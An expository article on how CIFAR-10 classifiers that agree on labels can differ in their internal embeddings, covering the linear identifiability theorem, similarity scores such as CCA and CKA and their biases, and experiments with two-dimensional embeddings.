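# How CIFAR-10 classifiers that agree on labels can differ in their internal representations

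## What it means for two classifiers to agree on labels and differ inside

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list, and answers with the most probable one. Most image classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers (the weights) start out random and change during training until most of the answers are right. Because the starting weights are random, two training runs on the same pictures end with different weights. The two resulting networks tend to be about equally accurate, but they may work differently inside.

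"Inside" here mostly means one place: the list of numbers that a network computes for an image just before its output layer turns that list into scores for the labels. One can treat the list as a point in space and ask which images lie near which. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity*, trained the same network repeatedly on a standard set of photographs, CIFAR-10, and compared two of the runs, which had almost the same test loss. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships. In the other they lay between the automobiles and the horses. (These networks had only two numbers per image to work with, far fewer than usual, and it is not obvious how much hangs on that.)

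Some internal differences between classifiers that agree on labels are real, while others are only a change of coordinates. Telling them apart requires a few definitions and one theorem.

### The dataset

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, which he created with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton as a labelled subset of a much larger collection of tiny images. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images, for totals of 50,000 and 10,000. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

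CIFAR-10 has only ten labels, which limits what the theory can guarantee. Each image also has exactly one label, so a photograph of a cat is labeled "cat" with no indication of whether "dog" or "truck" would be the more reasonable mistake.

### Embeddings, unembeddings and logits

Call the image x and a label y. The embedding f(x) is a vector of M numbers, and computing it takes up nearly the whole network. The unembedding g(y) is also a vector of M numbers, and the network holds one for each label. To score a label, the network takes the inner product of the two vectors, written f(x)ᵀg(y): multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

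p(y | x) = exp( f(x)ᵀg(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x)ᵀg(y′) )

The sum in the denominator runs over all labels y′, so the probabilities add up to one. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) writes classifiers this way. In an ordinary network, f is everything from the input up to the layer before the scores, and g(y) is the column of the last weight matrix that belongs to label y. If the last layer also adds a constant (a bias) to each score, appending a 1 to the embedding and the constant to the unembedding keeps the formula valid. The paper uses this general form because it also covers many other models, including language models such as GPT-2, where the "label" is the next token of text.

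The logits are the scores before the softmax. Only the differences between them affect the softmax's output, because adding a constant such as 7 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(7), which cancels. For convenience, all logits below are centered by subtracting their mean, so that they sum to zero.

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is −log p(y | x) with y the correct label. The loss is zero if the network gives the correct label probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls to zero. To compare two networks with each other one needs a different quantity, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

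KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(y | x) · log( p(y | x) / p′(y | x) )

The sum again runs over the labels. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and for a whole dataset we average over the images. If p puts all its probability on the correct label, the KL divergence from p to a network equals that network's cross-entropy. More generally, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the labels are drawn at random from a model p, the expected loss of another model p′ exceeds that of p by exactly the KL divergence between them. Minimizing the loss therefore minimizes a KL divergence, which makes KL divergence a natural first measure of the distance between two trained classifiers.

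A small example with invented numbers illustrates the quantities. The input is a photograph of a cat, and the example assumes only three labels.

| Network | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Probabilities (cat, dog, truck) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, −4 | 0.880, 0.119, 0.0008 |
| B | 2, 1, −3 | 0.727, 0.268, 0.0049 |
| C | 8, −2, −6 | 0.99995, 0.000045, 0.0000008 |
| D | 8, −6, −2 | 0.99995, 0.0000008, 0.000045 |

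On this image, network A has a cross-entropy of −log 0.880, or 0.128 nats, and network B has 0.318 nats. The KL divergence is 0.070 nats from A to B and 0.087 nats from B to A. The two values differ because the KL divergence weights each label by its probability in the network named first.

### Three grades of agreement

All four networks in the table give "cat" as their top label, although A assigns it a much higher probability than B does. Agreement on the top label is the weakest kind, and accuracy depends only on that label. Two classifiers' prediction agreement is the share of images on which they give the same top label.

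A stricter definition of agreement requires the two networks to give nearly the same probability to every label, and C and D meet it. The probabilities in their rows differ by at most 0.00005, and the KL divergence between C and D is 0.00018 nats, nearly 400 times smaller than between A and B.

Requiring nearly the same logits is stricter still, and C and D fail this test badly because their scores for "dog" and "truck" are swapped. On this picture, C makes "dog" about 55 times as probable as "truck", and D does the reverse. The Euclidean distance between logits (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 1.41 for A and B and 5.66 for C and D, so C and D are four times as far apart in logits even though they are much closer in probability.

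If no logit differs by more than ε between two networks, then no log-probability differs by more than 2ε, so close logits guarantee close probabilities. Close probabilities in turn guarantee the same label, except where two labels are nearly tied for the top. But close probabilities don't guarantee close logits, because the softmax maps every very negative logit to a probability near zero, where large differences in logits can become tiny differences in probability.

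Training does not directly address this either. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label, and C and D give "cat" exactly the same probability, so they have the same loss on this image.

The swap would matter little if it happened on a single photograph, but suppose it happens on cat pictures generally. A logit is an inner product, so a relatively high score for "dog" means that the picture's embedding leans toward the unembedding of "dog". Cat embeddings would then lean toward the "dog" unembedding in C and the "truck" unembedding in D. This would suggest that C and D arrange the classes differently, but it wouldn't be enough to conclude that they do, because the same arrangement can appear in many different coordinates.

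### Why raw coordinates are no basis for comparison

Suppose a network has two-dimensional embeddings that form a roughly round cloud. It gives one image the embedding (1, 2), and its unembedding for "cat" is (3, 1), so the image's "cat" logit is 1·3 + 2·1 = 5. Now make a second network by multiplying the first coordinate of every embedding by 10 and dividing the second by 10, then dividing the first coordinate of every unembedding by 10 and multiplying the second by 10. The image's embedding becomes (10, 0.2) and the "cat" unembedding becomes (0.3, 10), but the logit is still 3 + 2 = 5. Every other logit is also unchanged for every image, and so is every probability. The second network's embeddings form a long, thin cloud, even though the two networks behave identically.

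The same trick works with any invertible M-by-M matrix A, meaning any matrix whose effect another matrix can undo. Apply A to the embeddings and its inverse transpose, A⁻ᵀ, to the unembeddings, and the two cancel:

( A f′(x) )ᵀ ( A⁻ᵀ g′(y) ) = f′(x)ᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ g′(y) = f′(x)ᵀ g′(y)

Rotations, reflections, stretches, shears and reorderings of coordinates are all matrices of this kind. Reorderings come up in practice because hidden units have no fixed order, so one network might compute in unit 4 what another computes in unit 31. Adding the same vector to all the unembeddings also leaves the output probabilities unchanged, because it adds the same number to all the logits of an image and the softmax cancels it. To remove this freedom, one picks a reference label y₀, called the pivot, and works with the shifted unembeddings g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀).

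Two models are linearly equivalent when a single invertible matrix A accounts for the whole difference between them:

f(x) = A f′(x) and g₀(y) = A⁻ᵀ g₀′(y), for every image x and every label y.

Linearly equivalent models give the same probabilities, as the calculation above shows, so it would be odd to say that they differ inside in any way relevant to the task. A fair comparison of embeddings should therefore ignore differences that an invertible matrix can remove, and some similarity scores, such as mean canonical correlation, do so by construction. Many other differences can't be removed this way. In the plane, an invertible linear map can rotate, flip or squash a ring of class clusters around the origin, but it can only preserve or reverse their order around the ring. If trucks are between automobiles and ships in one network and between automobiles and horses in another, and each class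 is a tight cluster in its own direction, no invertible matrix can map one arrangement onto the other.

Whether a linear change of coordinates is harmless depends on how the embeddings are used. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, point out that a second classifier trained on the embeddings may be unaffected, because flat boundaries between classes stay flat. They contrast this with a causal discovery method that even a rotation would ruin, because it tests the learned coordinates one at a time for statistical independence. For such uses they alter the model, for example by forbidding negative features, so that the only changes still possible are reordering the coordinates and rescaling or shifting each one. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers don't have a guarantee that strong.

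### The linear identifiability theorem

Linear equivalence implies equal probabilities and, surprisingly, the converse holds under one condition. Statisticians call a model identifiable when its output distribution determines a single value for the quantity they want to learn. The weights of a neural network are never identifiable, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the outputs. Under the same condition, however, its embeddings are identifiable up to an invertible matrix.

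Khemakhem and co-authors proved a version of this in early 2020 for models that, in reverse of a classifier, give a probability density for the image given the label. Their normalizing constant depends on the label and not on the image, so the subtraction in the proof below doesn't remove it, and the result holds up to a matrix plus a constant shift. Roeder and colleagues proved the version for classifiers a few months later. Lachapelle and colleagues published a related result in 2023 in work on multi-task learning, and Nielsen and colleagues combined the three into the form given here.

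A model satisfies the diversity condition if its embeddings over all images span all M dimensions and its shifted unembeddings over all labels do too. The shifted unembedding of the pivot label is zero, so spanning M dimensions requires at least M + 1 labels.

**Theorem.** Suppose two models have the same labels and the same number of dimensions M, and one of them satisfies the diversity condition. If their probabilities match for every image and every label, the models are linearly equivalent.

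The proof is short. Take logarithms in the softmax formula:

log p(y | x) = f(x)ᵀg(y) − log Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the denominator, which is the same for all labels. Write the same line for the pivot y₀ and subtract. The awkward term log Z(x) drops out:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)ᵀg₀(y)

The left side, the log-odds of y against the pivot, contains nothing but output probabilities. If the two models have equal outputs, their right sides must be equal too:

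f(x)ᵀg₀(y) = f′(x)ᵀg₀′(y)

By diversity there are M labels whose shifted unembeddings in the first model are linearly independent. Put these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix L, and the corresponding vectors of the second model as the columns of L′. The M equations become one, Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and because L is invertible,

f(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ f′(x) = A f′(x)

The matrix A is the same for every image x. It is also invertible, because the embeddings f(x) = A f′(x) span all M dimensions. The embeddings f′(x) must then span the space as well. Substituting A f′(x) for f(x) in the equation between the two models gives f′(x)ᵀ( Aᵀg₀(y) − g₀′(y) ) = 0 for every x. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to a set that spans the space, so g₀(y) = A⁻ᵀg₀′(y), which completes the proof.

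Intuitively, M log-odds are M measurements of a point with M coordinates. When M = 2 and cat is the pivot, the log-odds of dog and truck determine an image's position relative to the unembeddings, and two networks that give the same log-odds can differ only in their axes. Any pivot and any M labels give the same A, as long as L is invertible.

Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition's requirement on the unembeddings mild for neural networks, because randomly initialized vectors are linearly dependent with probability zero. The condition also needs at least as many shifted unembeddings as the embedding has dimensions. Language models usually have enough. GPT-2, for example, has around 50,000 tokens and embeddings with dimensions in the thousands at most. CIFAR-10 has only ten labels, which give nine shifted unembeddings, so the theorem covers embeddings of at most nine dimensions,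 while a standard ResNet-18 has 512. The subtraction still works in such a full-width network, and equal outputs still fix the part of the embedding that lies within the span of the nine vectors. The other 503 or more dimensions do not affect the output probabilities, so the theorem does not rule out two full-width networks that give identical probabilities on every image and differ arbitrarily in those dimensions.

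Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that the requirement may be restrictive for image classification with few classes. Marconato and colleagues also prove a weaker theorem for models that lack diversity. But for networks of ordinary width, similar outputs imply similar embeddings only under some further assumption, such as that training tends to fill the spare dimensions in the same way each time.

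### From equal outputs to nearly equal outputs

The theorem also assumes that the two networks' outputs are exactly equal for every image and every label. Nielsen and colleagues stress that independently trained networks almost never meet this assumption, even when they share training data. A difference in the sixth decimal place on one image is enough to violate it. Strictly, then, the theorem does not apply to any two networks that anyone is likely to train separately. Its practical interest depends on whether its conclusion still holds approximately when the outputs are nearly equal.

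Some early evidence supported that hope. Roeder and colleagues trained a word-embedding model twice on a large collection of text, using two-dimensional embeddings, and then fitted a single matrix to map the first set of embeddings onto the second. The raw coordinates were quite different, but the two sets nearly coincided after the mapping. Across their experiments, the fit improved with more data, larger networks and longer training. But they did little with supervised classifiers beyond a simulation on artificial data.

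The proof itself gives a reason for caution. Let δ(x) stand for the M differences between the two models' log-odds on image x. When the outputs are not quite equal, the last step of the argument for the embeddings becomes

f(x) = A f′(x) + L⁻ᵀδ(x)

The leftover term depends on differences in log-odds, which can be large even when the differences in probability are small. For example, networks C and D have a KL divergence of 0.00018 nats on one image, but δ is (4, −4) there with cat as the pivot. The inverse of L can enlarge the term further if the shifted unembeddings are nearly linearly dependent, which can happen even though exact dependence has probability zero.

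The embeddings of such a pair might still be close to linearly equivalent. Some matrix other than A might fit them better, or the leftover term might be small on most images or close to a linear function of f′(x). Training might also avoid producing pairs that are far from equivalent, even though the loss does not penalize them. The theorem therefore does not settle whether two classifiers with nearly equal outputs must have nearly equivalent representations.

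## How the similarity of two representations is measured

A similarity score takes the embeddings that two networks compute for the same images and returns a single number. Each score has a rule for which changes to the embeddings don't count as differences. For example, if a score stays at its maximum when one network's embeddings are rotated, it doesn't count rotation as a difference. Linear equivalence suggests one such rule. Researchers also use scores with other rules, and two scores can give very different results for the same pair of networks.

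Two similarity measures can give different scores to the same pair of networks, even when the networks output the same probabilities. Suppose one network places the images a, b, c and d at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A second network has the same embeddings with the second axis stretched tenfold, so b is at (0, 10) and d is at (0, −10). Its unembeddings cancel the stretch, so both networks output the same probabilities. Their mean canonical correlation (m_CCA) is 1, the maximum, but their linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is only 0.71.

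In the formulas below, X is a table of the first network's embeddings, with one row for each of n images and one column per coordinate. Y is the corresponding table for the second network. Both tables are centered, so each column averages zero. The formulas work for any hidden layer, not only the last.

### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for directions that two networks share. Take a weighted sum of the first network's coordinates and a weighted sum of the second's, and choose the weights so that the two resulting lists of n numbers correlate as strongly as possible. That correlation is ρ₁. Then find the best pair of weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, which gives ρ₂, and continue until the narrower network runs out of dimensions. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical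 correlation*, show how to get all the values at once, as the singular values of the matrix

Σ_XX^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_YY^(−1/2)

where Σ_XX and Σ_YY are the covariance matrices of the two sets of embeddings and Σ_XY is the covariance between them. The outer factors rescale and decorrelate each cloud of points until it has the same spread in every direction, which removes any stretch or shear. The mean of the M correlations is m_CCA.

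In the four-point example, the variances are both 0.5 in the first network and are 0.5 and 50 in the second. The covariances between matching axes are 0.5 and 5. Dividing each covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives 0.5/0.5 = 1 and 5/5 = 1, so m_CCA is 1.

The plain mean counts every direction equally, which is reasonable for two dimensions but less so for a layer with hundreds. Morcos and colleagues compared a layer of a CIFAR-10 network at many points during training with the same layer at the end, and found that many of the correlations kept changing long after the network's performance had settled. They then separated the 100 directions that had converged best by mid-training from the 100 that had converged worst. The best 100 stayed stable, while the worst 100 quickly became uncorrelated with the rest of training. Morcos and colleagues concluded that the worst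 100 are mostly noise and that the plain mean therefore tends to underestimate similarity.

Two variants are meant to correct for this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2017, first discards each network's low-variance directions, keeping just enough directions to explain a fixed share of the variance, typically 99%, and then averages the correlations. In the stretched network above, however, the second axis alone has 99.01% of the variance, so SVCCA drops the first axis. Images a and c then coincide, but the score is still 1.

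Morcos and colleagues proposed projection-weighted CCA, which keeps all the directions but replaces the mean with a weighted mean, Σ αᵢρᵢ. The weight αᵢ is proportional to Σ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|, where hᵢ lists the values of the i-th canonical direction over the images, zⱼ lists the outputs of unit j, and the sum runs over the units of one network. Directions that account for more of the units' outputs therefore get more weight. On artificial data with known shared and unshared parts, the plain mean fell as the unshared part grew, while the weighted mean changed little. But the weights come from only one of the two networks, so swapping the networks can change the score. The weights also depend on individual units, so even rotating the representation can change the score.

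### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, start from pairs of images instead of directions. The product XXᵀ is an n-by-n table whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the embeddings of images i and j. One builds the same table for the second network, treats both tables as long vectors, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

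CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / ( ‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖ ) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The second form gives the same score but uses much smaller matrices when there are more images than units. For the four points, XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 2 and 200, and YᵀX has 2 and 20, with zeros elsewhere. The score is (4 + 400) / (2.83 × 200.01) ≈ 0.71.

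Stretching the second network's cloud further barely lowers the score, which can't fall below 1/√2 (about 0.71) as long as the first network's cloud is round. But if the first cloud is stretched tenfold along one axis and the second tenfold along the other, linear CKA is 800/40,004, or about 0.02, although an invertible matrix still maps either set of points exactly onto the other.

Linear CKA compares two embeddings by their inner product. A common alternative replaces the inner product with exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two embeddings and σ is a fraction of the median distance. A small σ emphasizes close pairs. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from both versions in most experiments, and most later work uses the linear one.

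### d_SVD and neighbor overlap

Nielsen and colleagues needed a score that they could connect mathematically to a distance between outputs, so they defined d_SVD, based on a technique from partial least squares. After each coordinate is divided by its standard deviation, d_SVD is 1 minus the average singular value of the matrix of covariances between the two networks' coordinates. It is 0 when the standardized embeddings differ only by a rotation. CCA also removes correlations between coordinates within each network, whereas d_SVD removes only differences of scale, so a shear can raise d_SVD above 0 while m_CCA stays at 1.

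When d_SVD is computed on raw embeddings, its value can change if either model is replaced with a linearly equivalent one. In their theorem, Nielsen and colleagues instead compute it on Lᵀf(x), the log-odds of M labels against the pivot. Linearly equivalent models have the same log-odds, so the replacement doesn't change this version of d_SVD.

Neighbor overlap is a more local measure. It is the share of an image's k nearest neighbors that are the same in both networks, averaged over all images. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses a score of this kind with k = 10 to corroborate its CKA results. Rotation and uniform scaling don't change the overlap, and neither does moving whole groups of images, as long as every image keeps the same neighbors. The score is therefore poorly suited to showing where the classes lie relative to one another. If each CIFAR-10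 class forms a tight cluster of 1,000 test images, an image's ten nearest neighbors all belong to its own class, and the overlap is the same whether the truck cluster lies beside the ships or beside the horses.

The table lists four scores for the four-point example. It shows 1 − d_SVD, with d_SVD computed on the raw embeddings, so that a higher score always means more similar representations.

| Change in the second network | m_CCA | 1 − d_SVD | Linear CKA | Neighbor overlap (k = 2) |
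|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or uniform enlargement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second axis stretched tenfold | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| First coordinate added to the second | 1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Images b and c trade places | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the trade in the last row changes the order of the images around the ring. No invertible matrix can undo it, and all four scores fall. But linear CKA also falls to 0.71 for a stretch that has no effect on the outputs, compared with 0.5 for the trade, so we couldn't tell from a CKA of, for example, 0.6 which of the two had happened.

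### Which changes should count

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should stay the same under rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, and under no other linear maps. Their first argument is a theorem about layers with at least as many units as there are images. If the embeddings in such a layer are linearly independent, an invertible matrix can move them to any other linearly independent positions. A score that is unaffected by invertible matrices must then give the same result for every such layer. CCA is one of these scores, so it would give two unrelated layers the same score as two identical ones. Layers this large occur in practice, since a convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid has 65,536 units and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

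Using somewhat more images than units reduces the spurious similarity between unrelated layers but doesn't eliminate it. For two unrelated random layers of p units each, compared on n images, the expected mean of the squared canonical correlations is about p/n. With 512 units, that is 0.05 for 10,000 images but 0.51 for 1,000. For two-dimensional embeddings, this value is negligible.

Their other arguments concern training. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs changes training, but rotating them leaves the distribution of training runs the same, given the usual random starting weights. They also found that the largest principal components (the directions of greatest variance) looked alike in CIFAR-10 networks trained from different seeds. A score that ignores scale misses this similarity, because it gives the same value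 to networks that match only in their large components as to networks that match only in their small ones. In their own test, which was to match corresponding layers across seeds, CKA did far better than the CCA scores.

Nielsen and colleagues start from the outputs instead. They think a score should be unaffected by exactly those changes that leave the model's probabilities the same. By this standard, CKA is too strict because it penalizes the stretch in the example, and CCA is slightly too lenient because it compares only the embeddings. If a network's unembeddings for "dog" and "truck" are swapped, the embeddings stay the same, so m_CCA is 1, but the new network labels dogs as trucks. Linear equivalence rules this out by requiring the unembeddings to change along with the embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues claim only that their own measure allows a proof and captures the main features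 of similarity, not that it is the right one.

The disagreement comes largely from asking different questions. Kornblith's arguments make sense for studying what training tends to produce, since training favors some scales over others. If the question is whether two networks that agree on outputs must arrange images alike, a stretch that the unembeddings cancel should not count as a difference, so m_CCA is the better choice for narrow networks. The argument for it is much weaker in a full-width network, because m_CCA gives the hundreds of dimensions that don't affect the probabilities the same weight as the few that do.

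### Dominant directions and shifted points

A weakness of linear CKA is that a few high-variance directions can largely determine its value. Kornblith and colleagues show that it sums the squared overlaps between the two networks' principal directions, weighting each by the product of the two directions' variances. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) finds that the effect of perturbing a single principal component on CKA grows with the square of that component's variance.

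*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) proposes a method that strengthens this weighting, at least for the linear version. The method turns each table of image similarities into the transition probabilities of a random walk over the images and compares the walks after t steps. The constant part of the transition matrix cancels, leaving the original similarity table raised to the power t, in which large variances dominate even more.

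Ding and colleagues (2021) proposed testing statistically whether a similarity score changes when a representation loses information that a classifier needs (sensitivity) and stays the same when a change has no functional effect (specificity). Linear CKA did poorly on sensitivity. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) reports that when Ding's team deleted low-variance principal components, CKA barely changed, even when the deletion significantly reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on the remaining components. Two representations can therefore have a high CKA even when one lacks useful information that the other contains.

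Davari and colleagues themselves studied how a low CKA can arise between representations that are almost the same. They copy a set of embeddings, split the copy into two groups, and move one group a distance c in a fixed direction. If the smaller group S is a fraction ρ of the images, then as c grows the linear CKA between original and copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √D

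where D is an effective number of dimensions, equal to 2 for a round cloud in the plane. Moving one of the four points in the example far away gives 1/3 · 1 · √2, or 0.47. When one image out of 10,000 moves, the first factor is about 0.0001, so a single outlier can bring the score close to zero.

One test of centered kernel alignment (CKA) used a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and the embeddings of 10,000 training images from the last layer before the output. Linear boundaries were fitted between the classes, and the embeddings of one class were then moved in a direction that crossed none of them. As the distance grew, CKA between the original and shifted embeddings fell quickly to near zero, while one linear classifier still labeled more than 90% of the images correctly in both sets. Moving a single image's embedding had the same effect, but only at a much greater distance.

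In another experiment, they retrained a CIFAR-10 network to change the CKA values between its own layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Raising the similarity between all layers reduced accuracy from 85.9% to 85.5%, and lowering it reduced accuracy to 85.4%. In the last hidden layer of the network with raised similarities, part of one class had moved away from everything else, much as in the theorem.

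These manipulations are deliberate, and Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter them. But they cite work by Nguyen and colleagues (2022) in which a few dominant images produced high CKA between the later layers of large networks without any manipulation. Davari and colleagues recommend using several scores together, including simple ones such as the Procrustes distance, which measures the difference that remains after rotating one set of embeddings to match the other as closely as possible.

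Redundant units can distort a similarity score as much as shifted images can. A network that computes one feature in 100 units has the same inner products as a network that computes it in one unit and multiplies it by ten. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can reduce linear CKA to zero between two networks that compute the same function. Noise can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) takes two otherwise identical representations and adds strong, irrelevant noise across many units to one of them. It derives an upper limit on CKA of order √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions of the clean representation and P is the number of inputs. For nine dimensions and 10,000 images, that is about 0.03.

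### Bias from small samples and shared inputs

Noise in both networks can raise the score instead. The diagonal entries of XXᵀ compare each image with itself, and they can dominate the table when the layer is wide and there are few images. Both tables then resemble the identity matrix, so the cosine between them is close to 1. For two layers of p independent random units and n images, the expected linear CKA is roughly p/(n + p). With 512 units, that is 0.05 for 10,000 images and 0.84 for 100.

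*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version that leaves out the diagonal and ranges from −1 to 1. But *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular debiased estimator can be arbitrarily small for perfectly aligned representations when researchers sample units as well as inputs. This is a serious problem for brain recordings, which miss most neurons, but in a trained classifier researchers can read every unit.

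Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no formula applied to a finite sample gives the true CKA on average, so the bias can't be removed entirely. The same holds for the squared Procrustes distance. They study the squared distance between the two centered similarity tables, which does have an unbiased estimator. The estimator's variance shrinks as the numbers of images and units grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on the input dimension. However, doubling all of one network's embeddings changes the distance, and they don't recommend the distance over other scores in general.

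The number of images needed depends on the similarity score. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA gave stable scores with 10,000 ImageNet images, while the most local version needed 30,000. This suggests that the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 images, is large enough for linear CKA, though the result comes from different images and networks.

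Using more images does not remove similarity that comes from the images themselves. Two images with nearly the same pixels tend to have similar representations in the early layers of any network, trained or not. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), Cui, Kumar and colleagues made two random networks by adding heavy noise to the weights of a trained ResNet-18, then compared their first layers on 20 CIFAR-10 images. The CKA between the random networks was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, even though the second pair should have much more in common.

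Their correction, deconfounded CKA, first computes a similarity table K⁰ from the raw pixels. For each network, it finds the multiple of K⁰ that best fits the network's similarity table and subtracts that multiple from the table. The remainder may have negative eigenvalues, which a valid similarity table can't have, so the method removes those before computing CKA as usual. After this correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. Because the comparison used only 20 images, some of the original 0.99 may also have come from the small-sample bias.

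Cui and colleagues checked that the correction preserves what CKA does well. They took five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and, for each layer of one network, looked for the most similar layer in another. With both versions of CKA, this was always the corresponding layer. A harder test was to distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, deconfounded CKA identified all the trained pairs, while ordinary CKA identified none or 28%, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block on, neither version identified more than 4%. The correction is therefore useful mainly in early layers. It does little for embeddings, where shared structure is more likely to come from the labels, since any two accurate classifiers place images of cats near each other.

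One can also compare a similarity score with the score unrelated representations would get. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses this baseline to test claims that large models of different kinds are converging on a common representation. Wider layers raise the baseline, and so does reporting only the best match among many pairs of layers. After correcting for both, the paper finds that most of the evidence for global convergence disappears, while the agreement between local neighborhoods remains significant.

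### What a low score means

A low linear CKA between two CIFAR-10 networks might mean that they arrange the classes differently, but it could also come from a stretch, a few outlying images, duplicated units or noise. If m_CCA is near 1 for the same pair and there are far more images than units, multiplying one representation by a matrix can remove the difference, and the networks could still give identical outputs.

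When the embeddings have at most nine dimensions and both networks satisfy the diversity condition, a low m_CCA shows that the networks' probabilities differ on at least one input, because, by the identifiability theorem, equal probabilities would make m_CCA equal to 1. The difference may be as small as the one between networks C and D, so a low m_CCA does not imply that the networks disagree about any label or that one is less accurate. In a full-width network, a low m_CCA does not even show that the probabilities differ, because the spare dimensions can lower the mean by themselves.

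One also can't tell from m_CCA which classes have moved. When b and c trade places in the four-point example, one canonical correlation stays at 1 and the other drops to 0, but two correlations of 0.5 would give the same m_CCA. Finding those classes requires fitting the best linear map between the two networks and checking which images it misplaces, or plotting the embeddings if they have only two dimensions.

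## Ten CIFAR-10 networks with two-dimensional embeddings

Nielsen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks represent each image with just two numbers, so a scatter plot can show the whole embedding space and which classes lie side by side. A ResNet-18 computes the embedding, but it outputs two numbers instead of the usual 512. A separate, much smaller network computes the unembedding of each label, using three layers of 128 units and an output layer of two. This network has only ten possible inputs, one per label, so in principle it can produce any ten vectors, as the last weight matrix of an ordinary classifier can.

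They trained ten of these networks from different random seeds with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, for 20,000 steps of 32 images each, or about 13 passes through the training set. They also trained ten networks with three-dimensional embeddings and ten with five-dimensional ones. Ten labels can satisfy the diversity condition in up to nine dimensions, so the identifiability theorem can apply to all thirty networks.

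### Why ten classes in a plane form a ring

Two dimensions leave little freedom in the overall shape. Doubling the length of an embedding doubles all its scores and leaves the top label the same, so only the direction of the embedding decides the label. Each label therefore comes out on top in one wedge of the plane, with its tip at the origin, and the ten wedges go around the origin like slices of a pie. (A label has a wedge only if its unembedding is a corner of the smallest convex polygon that contains all ten. If it lies inside the polygon, some other label always scores higher.)

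Every class has exactly two neighbors on the ring. Ten classes can go around a ring in 181,440 orders, counting mirror images as the same. As long as the clusters are tight, no invertible matrix can turn one order into another, and the difference is visible without computing a similarity score.

The position on the ring also determines how much a mistake adds to the loss. Suppose that the ten unembeddings have equal lengths and stand at equal intervals of 36 degrees, and that an image's embedding points straight at one of them. The score of the label k places away is then s·cos(36°·k), where s is the length of the embedding times the length of an unembedding. For the top label to get a probability of 95%, s has to be about 19. If the network is wrong with that much confidence, the loss on the image depends on where the correct label lies:

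| Position of the correct label | Loss on the image (nats) |
|---|---|
| Next to the predicted label | 3.7 |
| Two places away | 13.2 |
| On the opposite side of the ring | 38.1 |

At most three vectors in a plane can be at equal angles to one another, but in nine or more dimensions all ten unembeddings can be. A network that gives the same 95% to its predicted label then gives about 0.56% to each of the other nine, so a mistake at that confidence has a loss of 5.2 nats, whichever two classes the network has confused.

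### Which classes stay together

Automobile and truck are neighbors in all ten networks, and so are cat and dog. If the order of each ring were random, a given pair would be adjacent in one network with probability 2/9, and in all ten with probability of about 3 in 10 million. So the training data fixes part of the order. But 10,080 possible rings keep both pairs adjacent, and the ten networks don't all have the same one.

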